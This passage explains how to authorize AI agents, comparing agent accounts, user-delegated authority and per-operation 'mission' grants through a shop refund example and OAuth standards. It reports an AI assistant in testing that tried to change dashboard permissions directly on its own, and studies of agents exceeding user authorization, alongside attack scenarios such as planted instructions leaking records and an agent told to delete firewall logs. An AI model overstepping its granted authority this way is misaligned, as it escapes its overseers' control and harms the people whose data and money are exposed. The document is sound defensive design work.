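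Microsoft describes the same process, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first use involves only reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants a wider role than it meant to instead of redesigning the first one. Microsoft also warns that permissions can combine across systems, as in the leaks described earlier, but gives no figures on how often either problem occurs.

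Its remedies include regular access reviews, tools that analyse an agent's permissions together, and fresh approval whenever a workflow changes materially. Fresh approval is hard to apply to an agent. A programmer has to edit an ordinary program before it does something new, but an agent may take on a new kind of task because someone worded a request differently. If the agent's role is too narrow for the new task, the agent fails and someone complains, but if the role is broad enough, the work gets done and nobody has a reason to review the role.

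### The objection from six security agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with five agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The agencies accept much of the case for agent accounts and want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys. They object to accounts that hold too much authority and that nobody checks again after the first day.

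They illustrate this with an agent that handles a company's purchasing. To avoid friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. A log that attributes every action to one agent helps an investigator who already suspects that agent, but here it makes people slower to suspect it.

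In another of their scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have needed a new check for every request, and can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

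The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorization for each request at a central point, and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged call. Microsoft agrees that each service should recheck roles and scope instead of trusting the component that coordinates the agent. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, and it would stop the agent from using a permission that the company withdrew an hour ago. But it wouldn't narrow the role. If the shop's role allows a £200 refund on order 1183, a fresh check will allow it too.

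Other recommendations do address how broad the role is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit an agent's privileges to the minimum for its task, issue just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and forbid agents to change their own privileges. They would also replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends. These last measures go well beyond a role that someone reviews once. A credential that expires with the job has to come from a system that has a record of the job, so this approach is close to the view that authority should come from the approved operation.

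The scenarios are illustrations, and the agencies don't say how often companies make these mistakes. But they advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never with broad or unrestricted access. Giving an agent the shop's combined role would seem to conflict with that advice.

### One narrow account for each kind of workflow

Supporters of agent accounts can reasonably reply that one agent should not be given four jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what one hands to another. Identity systems can already support this. Microsoft's lets agents start from a common set of permissions and then have different ones of their own.

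If the shop sets up four agents with four accounts, each with its own review, an ordinary refund again runs under the tight role. The number of records the agent can read without needing them falls from 49,999 under the shared account to 1,999, a cut of 96%, and the refund ceiling falls from 125 times the approved sum to five times. The dangerous combination of reading any record and emailing any address also disappears, because the warranty agent can email only customers and the dispute agent can read only the records of customers with a dispute.

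The gain depends on how the agents hand work to each other. A front-desk agent that can pass work to all four can again do everything they can, unless each of them checks what it is being asked to do as well as which agent is asking.

This view also depends on someone creating an account for each agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains why this often doesn't happen. On platforms that host many agents, customers create a new agent for each chat channel, code repository or pipeline. The person who creates the agent usually isn't the person allowed to issue credentials for the systems it will use. The agents therefore end up sharing one credential, and the services they call can't tell which agent did what. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as an early exploration that doesn't represent his employer. He gives no data for the claim, but the incentive he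 describes is plausible.

Under his proposal, an administrator decides once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a statement for each agent that gives its identifier and properties such as its role, and the service that holds the data translates those properties into permissions. A new agent needs no further setup at the service. This would make narrow accounts much easier to set up, but it also changes what the administrator reviews. The administrator approves the permissions for a role such as "responder" and then has to rely on the platform to give that role to the right agents.

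Having more accounts also makes it easier to lose track of some. Microsoft lists out-of-date credentials and agent identities without owners among the common problems with agents. In Carleton's design, a platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it, and any remaining access ends when the last token expires. But the platform cannot yet tell the service that the agent has been permanently retired.

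However finely the shop divides its workflows, each account will still cover a kind of refund rather than a single order. Refunds on orders 1182 and 1183 are the same kind, so a role that allows a £40 refund on one allows it on the other. The shop could separate them only by making a new role for every order, which would amount to taking authority from the approved operation. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in access tokens, which an agent can typically use for many transactions and which therefore grant more access than any one of them needs. Their draft also doesn't cover how to translate a task, usually stated in ordinary language, into the permissions it requires.

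### Where the role and the operation nearly coincide

The view is most convincing for work that is the same every time. For the night run, the shop could build a tool that takes an order number, checks that the courier reported the parcel late and that the shop hasn't already refunded the £4, and then refunds it to the original card. A second tool could send that customer a standard email. The agent's role would then need permission to call only these two tools. The agent could still miss an order, but it couldn't change the amount or the recipient. A manager who approved this role would in effect have approved the operation, and would have little reason to approve each refund separately.

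An agent's tools have to be specific to its job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent's job is narrow and repetitive, but its write access also lets it delete logs, because installing a patch and deleting a log are both ways of writing to a disk.

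Work this regular may not need an agent. The same agencies suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, which may carry less risk, and a scheduled program could handle the late parcels without a language model. An agent is more useful when the input varies but the possible actions are fixed. If the shop wanted to sort incoming messages into six folders, a simple program would struggle with what customers write, but an agent could read each message and would need permission only to open it and choose a folder. If a message contained a planted instruction, the worst result would be a misfiled message.

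The clerk's refunds are a harder case, because the role has to allow for a different customer, order and amount with every request. A general assistant for the shop's staff is harder still. Its role would have to cover any job someone might give it, so a manager who reviewed the role would learn very little about what the assistant was going to do.

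## The view that an agent should have no more authority than the person who asked

A general assistant for the shop's staff needs a role broad enough for everyone who uses it. That breadth matters less if authority comes from the person who asked, because the assistant can then use only the permissions in its role that the person also has. When a trainee asks, for example, the assistant can't take actions reserved for managers.

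*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and treats the human user as the source of legitimate authority. It argues that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Microsoft says that teams often never decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, its user's or a mix of both. They discover the gap during an incident, when the logs record which tool the agent called but not who authorized the call.

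### The intersection rule

The easiest way to tie an agent to its user is to let it sign in as the user. WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026) describes what can go wrong. A senior engineer with full access asks an agent to "clean up old resources", and the agent deletes a copy of a live database, which the engineer had every right to delete. WorkOS, which sells sign-in and authorization software, recommends that each call satisfy two limits: what the user may do, and what the agent's own role allows. If U is the set of calls open to the user and R the agent's combined rights, the agent's effective authority is the intersection

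E = U ∩ R.

In WorkOS's example, the agent may read tickets, update tickets and read customer data. The user may read tickets, delete records, export data and use administrator functions. When the agent acts for the user, it can only read tickets, because that is the only permission they share.

Under this rule, a low-privileged user can't use the agent to do anything the user isn't allowed to do alone, however broad the agent's own permissions are. If the clerk asks for a £2,000 refund, the agent refuses because the clerk's limit is £200. The clerk also can't use the agent to read the 42,000 customer records that the clerk can't open alone.

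### What the rule leaves the refund agent

In the shop, the agent has every right the clerk has, so U ∩ R is U. The rule restricts the agent further if the shop also gives it the tight role described earlier.

| | Customer records | Refunds | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved operation | the customer on order 1182 | £40 on order 1182, to the original card | that customer |
| Clerk ∩ the agent's broad accounts | 8,000 customers | up to £200 | any address |
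| Clerk ∩ the tight role | at most 2,000 customers | up to £200 on recent orders, to the original card | addresses on the records of customers with recent orders |

With the broad accounts, the agent can still read 7,999 records it doesn't need. The tight role limits it to recent customers whom the clerk may also look up, or about 320 people if the clerk's customers are as likely as any others to have ordered recently.

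The result also depends on who asks. Suppose a manager who can see all 50,000 customers and refund £5,000 asks for the same £40 refund. With the broad accounts, E then equals R, so the rule removes nothing. WorkOS calls this the ceiling problem and relies on the agent's role to solve it.

The rule prevents the confused deputy problem between users, but a planted instruction could still make the agent leak any of the clerk's 8,000 records. WorkOS argues that the rule neutralizes such an attack when the agent's role excludes customer records or outside calls, but the refund agent needs to read a record and send an email. In the 2025 GitHub demonstration, the agent leaked private information even though it could access only what its user could. Surapani and colleagues conclude that limits on individual tools can't stop an agent from combining calls in this way, and that a check has to consider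 the earlier calls.

The rule can also remove authority that an agent should have. Hardy's compiler needed its own license to write usage statistics to a file that its users should not edit. Strictly limiting the compiler to permissions that its user also held would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics. The shop faces the same problem if the refund agent has to record each refund in a ledger closed to clerks. The shop could let the payment service write the entry under its own authority, but then some of the workflow's effects would no longer depend on the clerk's rights.

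### Exchanging one token for another

The payment service can apply the clerk's limit only if it receives information that the clerk made the request. Surapani and colleagues find that the large cloud providers' access systems often don't provide this information, because the service gets the agent's identity but not what the person delegated.

A standard way to supply it comes from OAuth, a family of protocols that let a program use someone's data at a service without having their password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another. The IETF published their specification as RFC 8693. For the refund, the exchange could run as follows:

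1. The clerk signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies the clerk, called the subject token. The software also has an actor token, which identifies the agent.
2. It sends both to an authorization server, naming the payment service as the place where it wants to use the new token and asking for a scope such as "refunds:create".
3. The server checks that both tokens are valid. The clerk's token may contain a "may_act" field that names who can act for the clerk, and the server can look for the agent there.
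4. The server applies its own policy and returns a new token. If the scope differs from the one requested, the server has to state it.
5. The software attaches the new token to the refund call, and the payment service reads from it that the agent is acting for the clerk.

WorkOS says this exchange enforces the intersection rule cryptographically. However, the specification by Jones and colleagues doesn't require the server to compute an intersection. It leaves the rights in the new token to each organisation's policy, so a server could issue a token granting rights the clerk lacks and still follow the standard. A valid signature identifies the server that issued the token but doesn't prove that the server compared the two sets of rights.

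Scopes are also too coarse to express the clerk's rights. The clerk and the agent may both have "refunds:create", so the intersection of their scopes is "refunds:create", which doesn't include the clerk's £200 limit. The payment service has to look up that limit itself, and if it looks up the agent's limit instead, it pays the £2,000 refund.

WorkOS says the user's rights should be checked at every tool call, because an employer may demote or dismiss someone during a long job. Under RFC 8693, the exchange happens once, and a later change to the clerk's token doesn't necessarily affect the token issued in exchange. One of the specification's sample tokens lasts a minute and others last an hour, so the agent could keep using a dismissed clerk's authority for up to an hour unless the shop has its own way to revoke tokens.

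### Delegation and impersonation

Jones and colleagues write that the new token can represent either delegation or impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both the agent and the clerk. Under impersonation, the token names only the clerk, so the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the clerk.

| Field in the new token | Impersonation | Delegation |
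|---|---|---|
| Subject: whose authority the token carries | the clerk | the clerk |
| Actor: who is using it | absent | the refund agent |
| Audience: where it works | the payment service | the payment service |
| Scope | refunds:create | refunds:create |

Impersonation doesn't have to give the agent more power, since the authorization server can limit the scope and lifetime of either kind of token. But if the token identifies only the clerk, a payment service can't apply a lower limit to agents and has to rely on the authorization server to have done so.

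Impersonation also makes investigation harder. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) argues that it makes forensic work nearly impossible, because a person's actions look the same as their agent's. That is probably too strong where the authorization server or the agent's software keeps its own log, but investigators could not tell from the payment service's records alone whether the clerk or the agent had sent the refund.

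Developers can easily implement impersonation by accident. Under the specification, delegation is impossible if the request contains no actor token. WorkOS describes a token that names the agent as actor, but its sample request sends only the user's token.

The delegated version has no common format either. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications define the actor field but no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors when one agent hands work to another, but a service must ignore those earlier actors when it decides on access. The limit of the clerk's authority can therefore still apply after a hand-off, but this mechanism does not carry over the first agent's narrower role.

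### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, whose platform hosts code and automates its testing and release, has built the rule into its product. To stop an agent from giving people information they weren't allowed to see, GitLab introduced a "composite identity", which links a service account to the person giving the instructions (GitLab, 2025).

When a team turns on an agent workflow for a project, GitLab creates a service account and adds it to the project with the Developer role. When someone starts the workflow, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but includes the person's user ID in its scopes, for example "user:123". According to GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity*, each request succeeds only if both the service account and the person have access to the resource. GitLab checks both itself, so it doesn't rely on another server having already calculated the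 permissions they share.

According to GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, a workflow gets the more restrictive of the person's role and the service account's role. If a Maintainer uses a service account with the lower role of Developer, the workflow has only a Developer's powers. The workflow can reach every project that both the person and the service account can reach, including ones where the person has never used it. Because an administrator can open every project in a group, only the service account's membership limits which projects an administrator's workflow can reach.

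The audit record lists the service account "on behalf of" the person. GitLab makes an exception for merge requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and counts the person as the author even though the agent wrote the change. Otherwise someone could ask an agent for code and then approve it as if a colleague had written it, which separation-of-duties rules are meant to prevent.

The audit events that list a workflow's data requests cover only one of GitLab's interfaces. They also omit cloning, which copies a whole repository, so an investigator has to look for clones in the individual job's logs.

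### Carrying the user's authority to other companies

GitLab manages both of the accounts it checks, but an airline may not know the agent booking a flight or what the agent's user wants. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for such a service to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

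Their design extends OpenID Connect, a standard through which an identity provider vouches for a user to other services. The user signs in to the provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token. The service then has three tokens to check:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and gives the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time. It can also state the agent's goal and limits.

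Identifying the agent has uses beyond access control. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can and opens every record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested a human review.

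The signed token also lets a user delegate less authority than they have. The clerk, who can read 8,000 customers' records, could sign over access to just one of them for an hour. South and colleagues make such limits optional and recommend stating them as lists of resources, because ordinary software can enforce a list even if someone has tricked the model. They propose that a language model could translate the user's plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to review, but they leave testing the accuracy of those translations to later work. They also acknowledge that lists suit resources better than open-ended tasks, such as refunding whatever a customer is owed.

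### When nobody is there to ask

The shop's night run has no clerk, so there is no U to intersect with R. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) holds that agents must function only with a user's delegation, so a manager would have to delegate the job in advance. RFC 8693 allows for this by letting a server issue a refresh token, which software can use to get new access tokens after the user has gone. The shop would then have to decide whose authority to store and for how long.

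Elastic sells software for searching and monitoring company data. Its *Workflow authorization* sets out rules for automated workflows in general. The way a run starts determines whose privileges it uses, unless a team assigns a service account.

| How the run starts | Whose privileges it uses |
|---|---|
| Someone starts it manually | that person's |
| On a schedule | those of the user who last saved the workflow |
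| An alert or detection rule fires | those of the user who last saved the rule |
| An event, such as a new comment | those of the user whose action caused the event |
| Another workflow fails | the same ones the failed workflow had |

Suppose the shop ran its night refunds under these rules. The manager saved the workflow, so it runs with the manager's privileges. If a clerk later fixes a typo in the customer email and saves the workflow, the next run has the clerk's privileges. Refunds of £4 are still within the limit, but the run can now read the records of only 8,000 customers, and refunds for everyone else may fail.

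But if nobody edited the workflow after the manager left, the refunds would continue under the manager's authority until a colleague saved the workflow again or switched it off and on. Elastic warns that deactivating a user doesn't update the stored key, which keeps working with the privileges it captured.

The rule for events would have stopped the workflow in the GitHub Agentic Workflows demonstration from reading the private file, because the workflow would have run with the outsider's privileges. But the same rule could let a low-privileged user write a workflow that waits for an administrator to comment and then runs with the administrator's privileges, unless other controls restricted who may write such workflows.

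Elastic also lets a team assign a service account to a workflow, which avoids the problem of departed employees. If the account disappears, the run fails rather than falling back on a user's privileges. But the account's rights replace the user's, so a clerk who starts the workflow by hand gets whatever the account allows, even if the clerk's own rights are narrower. With or without a service account, steps that connect to outside systems use separate stored credentials. If the shop's payment service were an outside system, the clerk's £200 limit would not apply there unless that service enforced it separately.

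GitLab has moved in the same direction. In January 2025, an agent with no linked person could access nothing, and the company was considering links to other kinds of principal. Scheduled workflows now run under a dedicated service account and are limited only by that account's role. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) likewise expect some agents to switch between independent work and work for a user, and think agents acting independently need their own credentials and permissions. Microsoft offers individual user accounts for agents that need to function as a "digital worker". The night run then has a user, but that user is the agent itself. So for unattended work, supporters of limiting agents to the user's authority mostly end up relying on the agent's account.

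### An agent that deserves less trust than its user

Some security specialists think an agent should have less authority than the person who asked, even when that person is present. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the head of security at the data-access vendor Immuta, argues that companies should treat agents as lower-trust identities. An employer gives someone broad access partly because it expects them to use judgement. Scott points out that an agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody considered when granting that access, so an agent shouldn't automatically be allowed to see everything its user can.

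*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. If the agent deleted them itself, it would be doing something Emily has the right to do but didn't ask for. In the paper's tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of cases, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Consulting may not have caused the difference, because agents may be more likely to ask when they are already being careful. But both rates are high enough to suggest that a user's rights are a poor predictor of what an agent will do with them.

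Supporters of the user's ceiling can accept all this and add a second limit. Harness (2026), which sells software for releasing other software, gives an agent no standing permission of its own. A developer declares the access that a job needs, and the platform creates a token for that run. It compares each declared permission with those of the person who started the run, and refuses to create the token if that person lacks one. When the run ends, it deletes the token. If D is the declared set, then

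E = U ∩ D,

and D can be far smaller than U. In Harness's example, an agent that has to run one deployment gets permission to execute that deployment and nothing else, even if the person who started it can edit or delete many others.

Harness keeps the user's identity on the token, whereas GitLab's token belongs to the service account. Harness's approach is closer to what RFC 8693 calls impersonation, although a separate record names the agent and the run for every outside call. Harness also claims that an agent can never have more access than the person running it. That holds for resources on its own platform. For outside services such as an issue tracker, Harness allows the tools that are on both the connection's list and the agent's list. This rule does not include the user's own permissions, so someone with no right to create issues might still do so through the agent, unless another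 control prevented it.

The second limit answers Scott's objection only if D is specific enough. He suggests asking vendors what happens when an authorized agent requests data that its task doesn't require. A Harness grant lists resource types and permitted actions, and can name individual resources. A similar grant for the shop could name order 1182, but someone would have to write a new one for every refund. A grant for refunds in general would have the same weakness as a role, since it would also cover order 1183.

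## The view that authority should come from the approved operation

On this view, each job gets its own grant of authority, even when two jobs are of the same kind. Software turns the clerk's request into a precise list of actions, targets and limits, and a person or a policy approves that list. The workflow may then do only what is on the list, even if the agent's account or the clerk has permission to do more.

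In terms of the earlier sets, the workflow's authority is A, the approved operation, rather than R or U ∩ R. The clerk's rights still limit what the clerk can approve.

Supporters of this view argue that a user's approval covers only the task or operation approved. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) proposes that a user approve a task once and that every token the agent later obtains stay within that approval. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) delegates one authorized operation at a time instead of a reusable secret. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, describes an employee asking for access to a dashboard. He writes that her "yes" covers "one request, not a role".

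### Certified procedures and permissions tied to tasks

The idea is older than language models. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most computer security work dealt with keeping information secret. They argued that a business that controls money and goods cares more about the integrity of its data.

In their model, a bookkeeper doesn't get permission to edit the ledger. The bookkeeper gets permission to run a particular program, called a transformation procedure, which someone has certified to change the ledger correctly. The system keeps a list of triples,

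(user, procedure, set of data items),

and refuses any change that isn't on it. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. The model treats a company's data as a description of something real, as *Commercial Security*, a summary from the University of Cambridge, explains, so staff can count the stock and compare it with the records.

Clark and Wilson would have the shop certify one refund procedure that reads the record, pays the original card and sends the email, in that order. The clerk would supply only an order number and an amount. This would prevent a refund to the wrong card, but the approval would cover a kind of job, so it wouldn't settle whether to refund order 1183. Certification also requires steps that someone can inspect beforehand, which an agent that chooses its own steps doesn't have. It was difficult even for ordinary programs. Clark and Wilson's paper led to a workshop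 in October 1987, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. At a later workshop, whose papers NIST also published, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker were still presenting work in progress on how to certify a procedure.

Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu tied permissions to tasks instead. In *Task-Based Authorization Controls* (1997), they started from the usual form of a permission, which names a subject, an object and an action. Permissions in this form are standing permissions. They added two elements, giving

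(subject, object, action, use count, authorization step).

The permission becomes active when the workflow reaches the step that needs it, and it expires after a set number of uses. The refund agent could then issue a refund only at the refund step, and only once. But someone still has to define the steps in advance.

### One access request from start to finish

Vuppala's article begins with an incident in testing. His team had built an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing a request, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

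He then works through a hypothetical case in which an employee asks the assistant for view access to a dashboard about one of the company's customers.

1. The workflow takes her identity from her signed-in session and finds the dashboard in a catalogue of those she may know about. If two dashboards match, it asks her to choose.
2. A policy check confirms that she works with this customer and may request viewing access.
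3. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms.
4. The workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
5. The request system compares the submission with this record and accepts it once.

The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard or access level needs a new confirmation.

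Accepting a request only once can cause trouble when the network fails. The system may save the request but lose the reply, so the agent can't tell whether to try again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new. The shop would need the same rule for refunds. If the refund goes through but the reply times out, a second identical call should return the first refund's reference number instead of paying another £40.

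While her request is pending, the employee asks the assistant to give her access anyway. The assistant tries, but the application refuses because the assistant's connection can only check access, not because of the approval record. A separate service holds the permission to change access. Once the designated approver has agreed, that service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the workflow's record and takes no input from the assistant. It also rechecks the employee's eligibility.

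Approving one operation limits an agent only if it cannot carry out other operations without approval. The design therefore depends partly on giving the agent a narrow account, as supporters of agent accounts recommend. Vuppala recommends testing the approved path, the direct attempt and the lost reply before release, but he gives no figures from such tests.

### Why Rich Authorization Requests may not be enough

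OAuth already has a format for precise requests, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), which the IETF published as RFC 9396. A program can send structured entries, called authorization details, in place of broad scopes. One of the standard's examples is a payment with an amount, a currency and the recipient's account. The shop's agent could therefore ask to refund £40 on order 1182, whereas with a scope it could ask only for "refunds:create".

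McGuinness uses this format but argues that it expresses authority without expressing the task that the authority serves. An entry also has no lifecycle of its own, so nothing marks it as finished when the task ends. He finds the same gap in OAuth's other parts. An access token's serial number identifies the token rather than the job. A refresh token preserves access without recording an approved limit. A consent record proves that someone agreed but doesn't govern what happens next. Every token can be valid and every call in scope while no component checks whether the approved task is still under way. His series *Mission-Bound OAuth* distinguishes whether a request is permitted now from whether the job should still be running.

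Suppose the clerk approves the refund and the customer then withdraws the complaint. If the agent obtained separate tokens for the record system, the payment service and the mail service, the shop has to find and cancel each one.

A defender of the existing standards could reply that one request under RFC 9396 can contain all three entries, and that a related specification, Grant Management, lets a company look up and revoke what a user has consented to. McGuinness answers that such a grant still lacks a task, protection against later alteration and a check on the task before each new token. This difference is small for a refund that takes a minute, and his own draft advises using ordinary OAuth where the credential lasts only as long as the task. The case for something new is stronger when a job runs for weeks, uses many services and passes between agents.

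### From a request to an approved mission

McGuinness proposes a new object called a mission, a lasting record of an approved task and the authority that goes with it. The proposal was published on 6 July 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, which is not a standard, and it expires on 7 January 2027. Others are working on similar ideas. Dick Hardt's exploratory draft, *AAuth-Mission* (2026), builds missions into a different protocol. Another individual draft on the IETF's site expresses a user's consent in the format of RFC 9396 and has the service verify it again before acting.

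In McGuinness's design, the agent's software begins by sending the authorization server a mission intent. The intent must contain the goal in plain words, the services the task needs and an expiry time. It can also contain written constraints, signs that the task is complete, and a list of exact permissions, called the proposed authority. The server treats all of this as untrusted, since a confused or manipulated agent may have written it.

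The server then derives an authority set. Each entry lists a resource, the permitted actions and any limits, such as a maximum amount. If the software proposed exact permissions, the server may only narrow them. In that case, the same intent under the same version of the server's policy must produce the same result, so an auditor can repeat the derivation. The server can instead generate permissions from the goal's wording, even with a language model, but McGuinness calls this the least portable option.

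Two companies' servers may derive different authority from the same request because the draft standardizes the form of the result but leaves the translation from a task into permissions to local policy. Kasselman and colleagues left out this translation, and it remains the hardest part to check. When nobody can yet list the exact targets of the work, the server can use limits that apply to every target, such as one customer and a maximum amount.

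Approval takes five steps:

1. The server authenticates the approver.
2. It establishes whose task this is. For the refund, the clerk fills both roles.
3. It displays the derived authority, with the goal and expiry time as context.
4. It computes a hash of the intent and a hash of the authority.
5. It creates the mission and marks it active.

In the third step, McGuinness's rules require the clerk to consent to the actual permissions, so a screen that displayed only "Refund the customer on order 1182" would break them. The server must also keep the agent's wording visibly separate from its own, so that the agent can't present a reassuring sentence as a limit on its permissions. Even with these rules, people may not understand what they approve.

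The draft relies on local policy to stop the clerk from approving a £2,000 refund. Every token also names the clerk as the person the agent is acting for, so the payment service could look up the £200 limit as a second check.

The authority can't grow after approval. If the original card turns out to be closed, someone has to approve a new mission before the agent can switch to a bank transfer.

### Two hashes and a mission claim

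A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Let i be the approved intent, a the authority set and v the server's identifier. McGuinness defines the two hashes, apart from their text encoding, as

intent_hash = SHA-256(J("mission-intent", v, i))

authority_hash = SHA-256(J("mission-authority-set", v, a)).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and J writes the data in one fixed form so that different computers get the same bytes. The labels prevent anyone from passing off one kind of hash as the other. Including v prevents anyone from presenting a set approved on one server as approved on another.

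If an employee later changed £40 to £400 in the stored authority, the authority hash would no longer match. If they changed the stated goal, the intent hash would no longer match. Keeping the two hashes separate lets a service receive evidence about the permissions without receiving the task description.

Each access token contains the permissions it grants and a mission claim, which consists of the mission's identifier, the server that approved the mission and the authority hash. The payment service usually can't recompute that hash, because it covers all three entries for the refund and a token for the payment service should contain only the refund entry. The service therefore relies on the server's signature, as it would with any other token. The hash is mainly useful to an investigator who has the full record.

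Two missions with identical authority have the same authority hash. If the clerk approved the refund twice by mistake, an investigator would need the mission's identifier to determine which approval a payment came from. McGuinness acknowledges that neither hash proves that the screen displayed the limits correctly.

### Narrowing and stopping

When the server issues a token with less than the full authority, it applies the subset rule. Let b be an approved entry and d the entry in the new token. The server may issue d only if

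resources(d) ⊆ resources(b), actions(d) ⊆ actions(b),

and every limit in b also appears in d with a value that is no broader. Leaving out a limit therefore counts as widening. From an entry with a £40 maximum, the server could issue a token for £30, but not one without a maximum. It also couldn't issue one for €30, because McGuinness defines no currency conversion.

This is an example of attenuation, which means narrowing authority each time it is passed on so that it can never grow. The same rule covers hand-offs between agents. By default, an agent can't pass on any entry, but an approver can allow it for particular agents or types of agent and can limit the length of the chain. That limit doesn't restrict how many agents can receive authority directly from the first.

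Suppose the refund agent asks the finance agent to settle order 1182. Under the default, the authorization server refuses to issue the finance agent a token from this mission. But the finance agent can still send the money using its own account. To prevent this, the bank-transfer service has to reject tokens without a mission claim, which McGuinness's draft allows it to do. If a company introduces missions but keeps accepting its old credentials, the agents' real authority is still R.

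A mission is active, revoked or expired, and the authorization server issues and renews tokens only while it is active. The person the task is for, the approver or an administrator must be able to revoke it by its identifier, without having any of its tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, which takes five minutes in McGuinness's example. A service that needs revocation to take effect sooner can check the mission's state with the authorization server on every request, if the server supports this.

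### The refund as an approval, field by field

For the refund, the approval could contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Goal | Refund £40 on order 1182 to the original card and email the customer |
| Services | Customer records, payments, email |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after the request |
| Maximum number of token issues | Three, one for each service |
| Person the task is for | The clerk |
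| Approver | The clerk |

The authorization server would derive three permissions from it:

| Resource | Action | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the customer on order 1182 | Read | None beyond the resource itself |
| Order 1182 at the payment service | Refund | At most £40, to the original card |
| The email service | Send | That customer's address only |

The shop could write this once as a template, then fill in the order, customer and amount from its own system for each refund before the clerk confirms.

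The £40 maximum uses a limit that McGuinness defines for all services. The draft doesn't define a limit for a destination card or a single email address, so the shop has to define both itself and make its services enforce them. The draft's closest limit for email restricts the recipient's domain, which would allow the agent to write to anyone who uses the same email provider as the customer. A service that supports missions must refuse any call with a limit it doesn't recognize. An older service that reads only scopes would ignore all the limits and apply a general permission to issue refunds.

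If the shop's services enforce every limit and accept only tokens from missions, the calls from the earlier examples turn out as follows:

| Attempted call | Result |
|---|---|
| Read another customer's record | Refused, because the approval names one record |
| Refund £400 on order 1183 | Refused, because the approval names order 1182 |
| Refund £2,000 on order 1182 | Refused, because the maximum is £40 |
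| Refund £40 on order 1182 to a new card | Refused, because the card is different |
| Email the customer's record to an outsider | Refused, because the address is different |
| Obtain a token for the accounting system | Refused by the authorization server |
| Refund £15 on order 1182 | Allowed |
| Refund £40 on order 1182 a second time | Allowed, unless the payment service has its own rule against it |

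Together, the clerk's rights and the tight role limited the agent to about 320 customers and refunds of up to £200. The approved operation limits it to one customer and £40, so it can't reach any other customer's data or money.

The last two rows show where the approval allows more than the clerk requested. The maximum applies to each refund separately, and McGuinness's draft limits neither the total amount nor the number of calls. The cap of three tokens doesn't help, because the agent can use one token for many calls. An agent that kept retrying after lost replies could pay the customer £40 several times within five minutes. McGuinness leaves running totals to an experimental companion specification. Vuppala's rule of accepting each request only once would solve the problem at the payment service.

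### A broker that acts only on a signed operation

Under the mission design, the agent's software still holds a reusable token. Yu and colleagues call this arrangement "authorization by exposure" and object that an attacker who gains control of the agent also gains any reusable credential it holds. They cite an audit that found that 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents leaked credentials.

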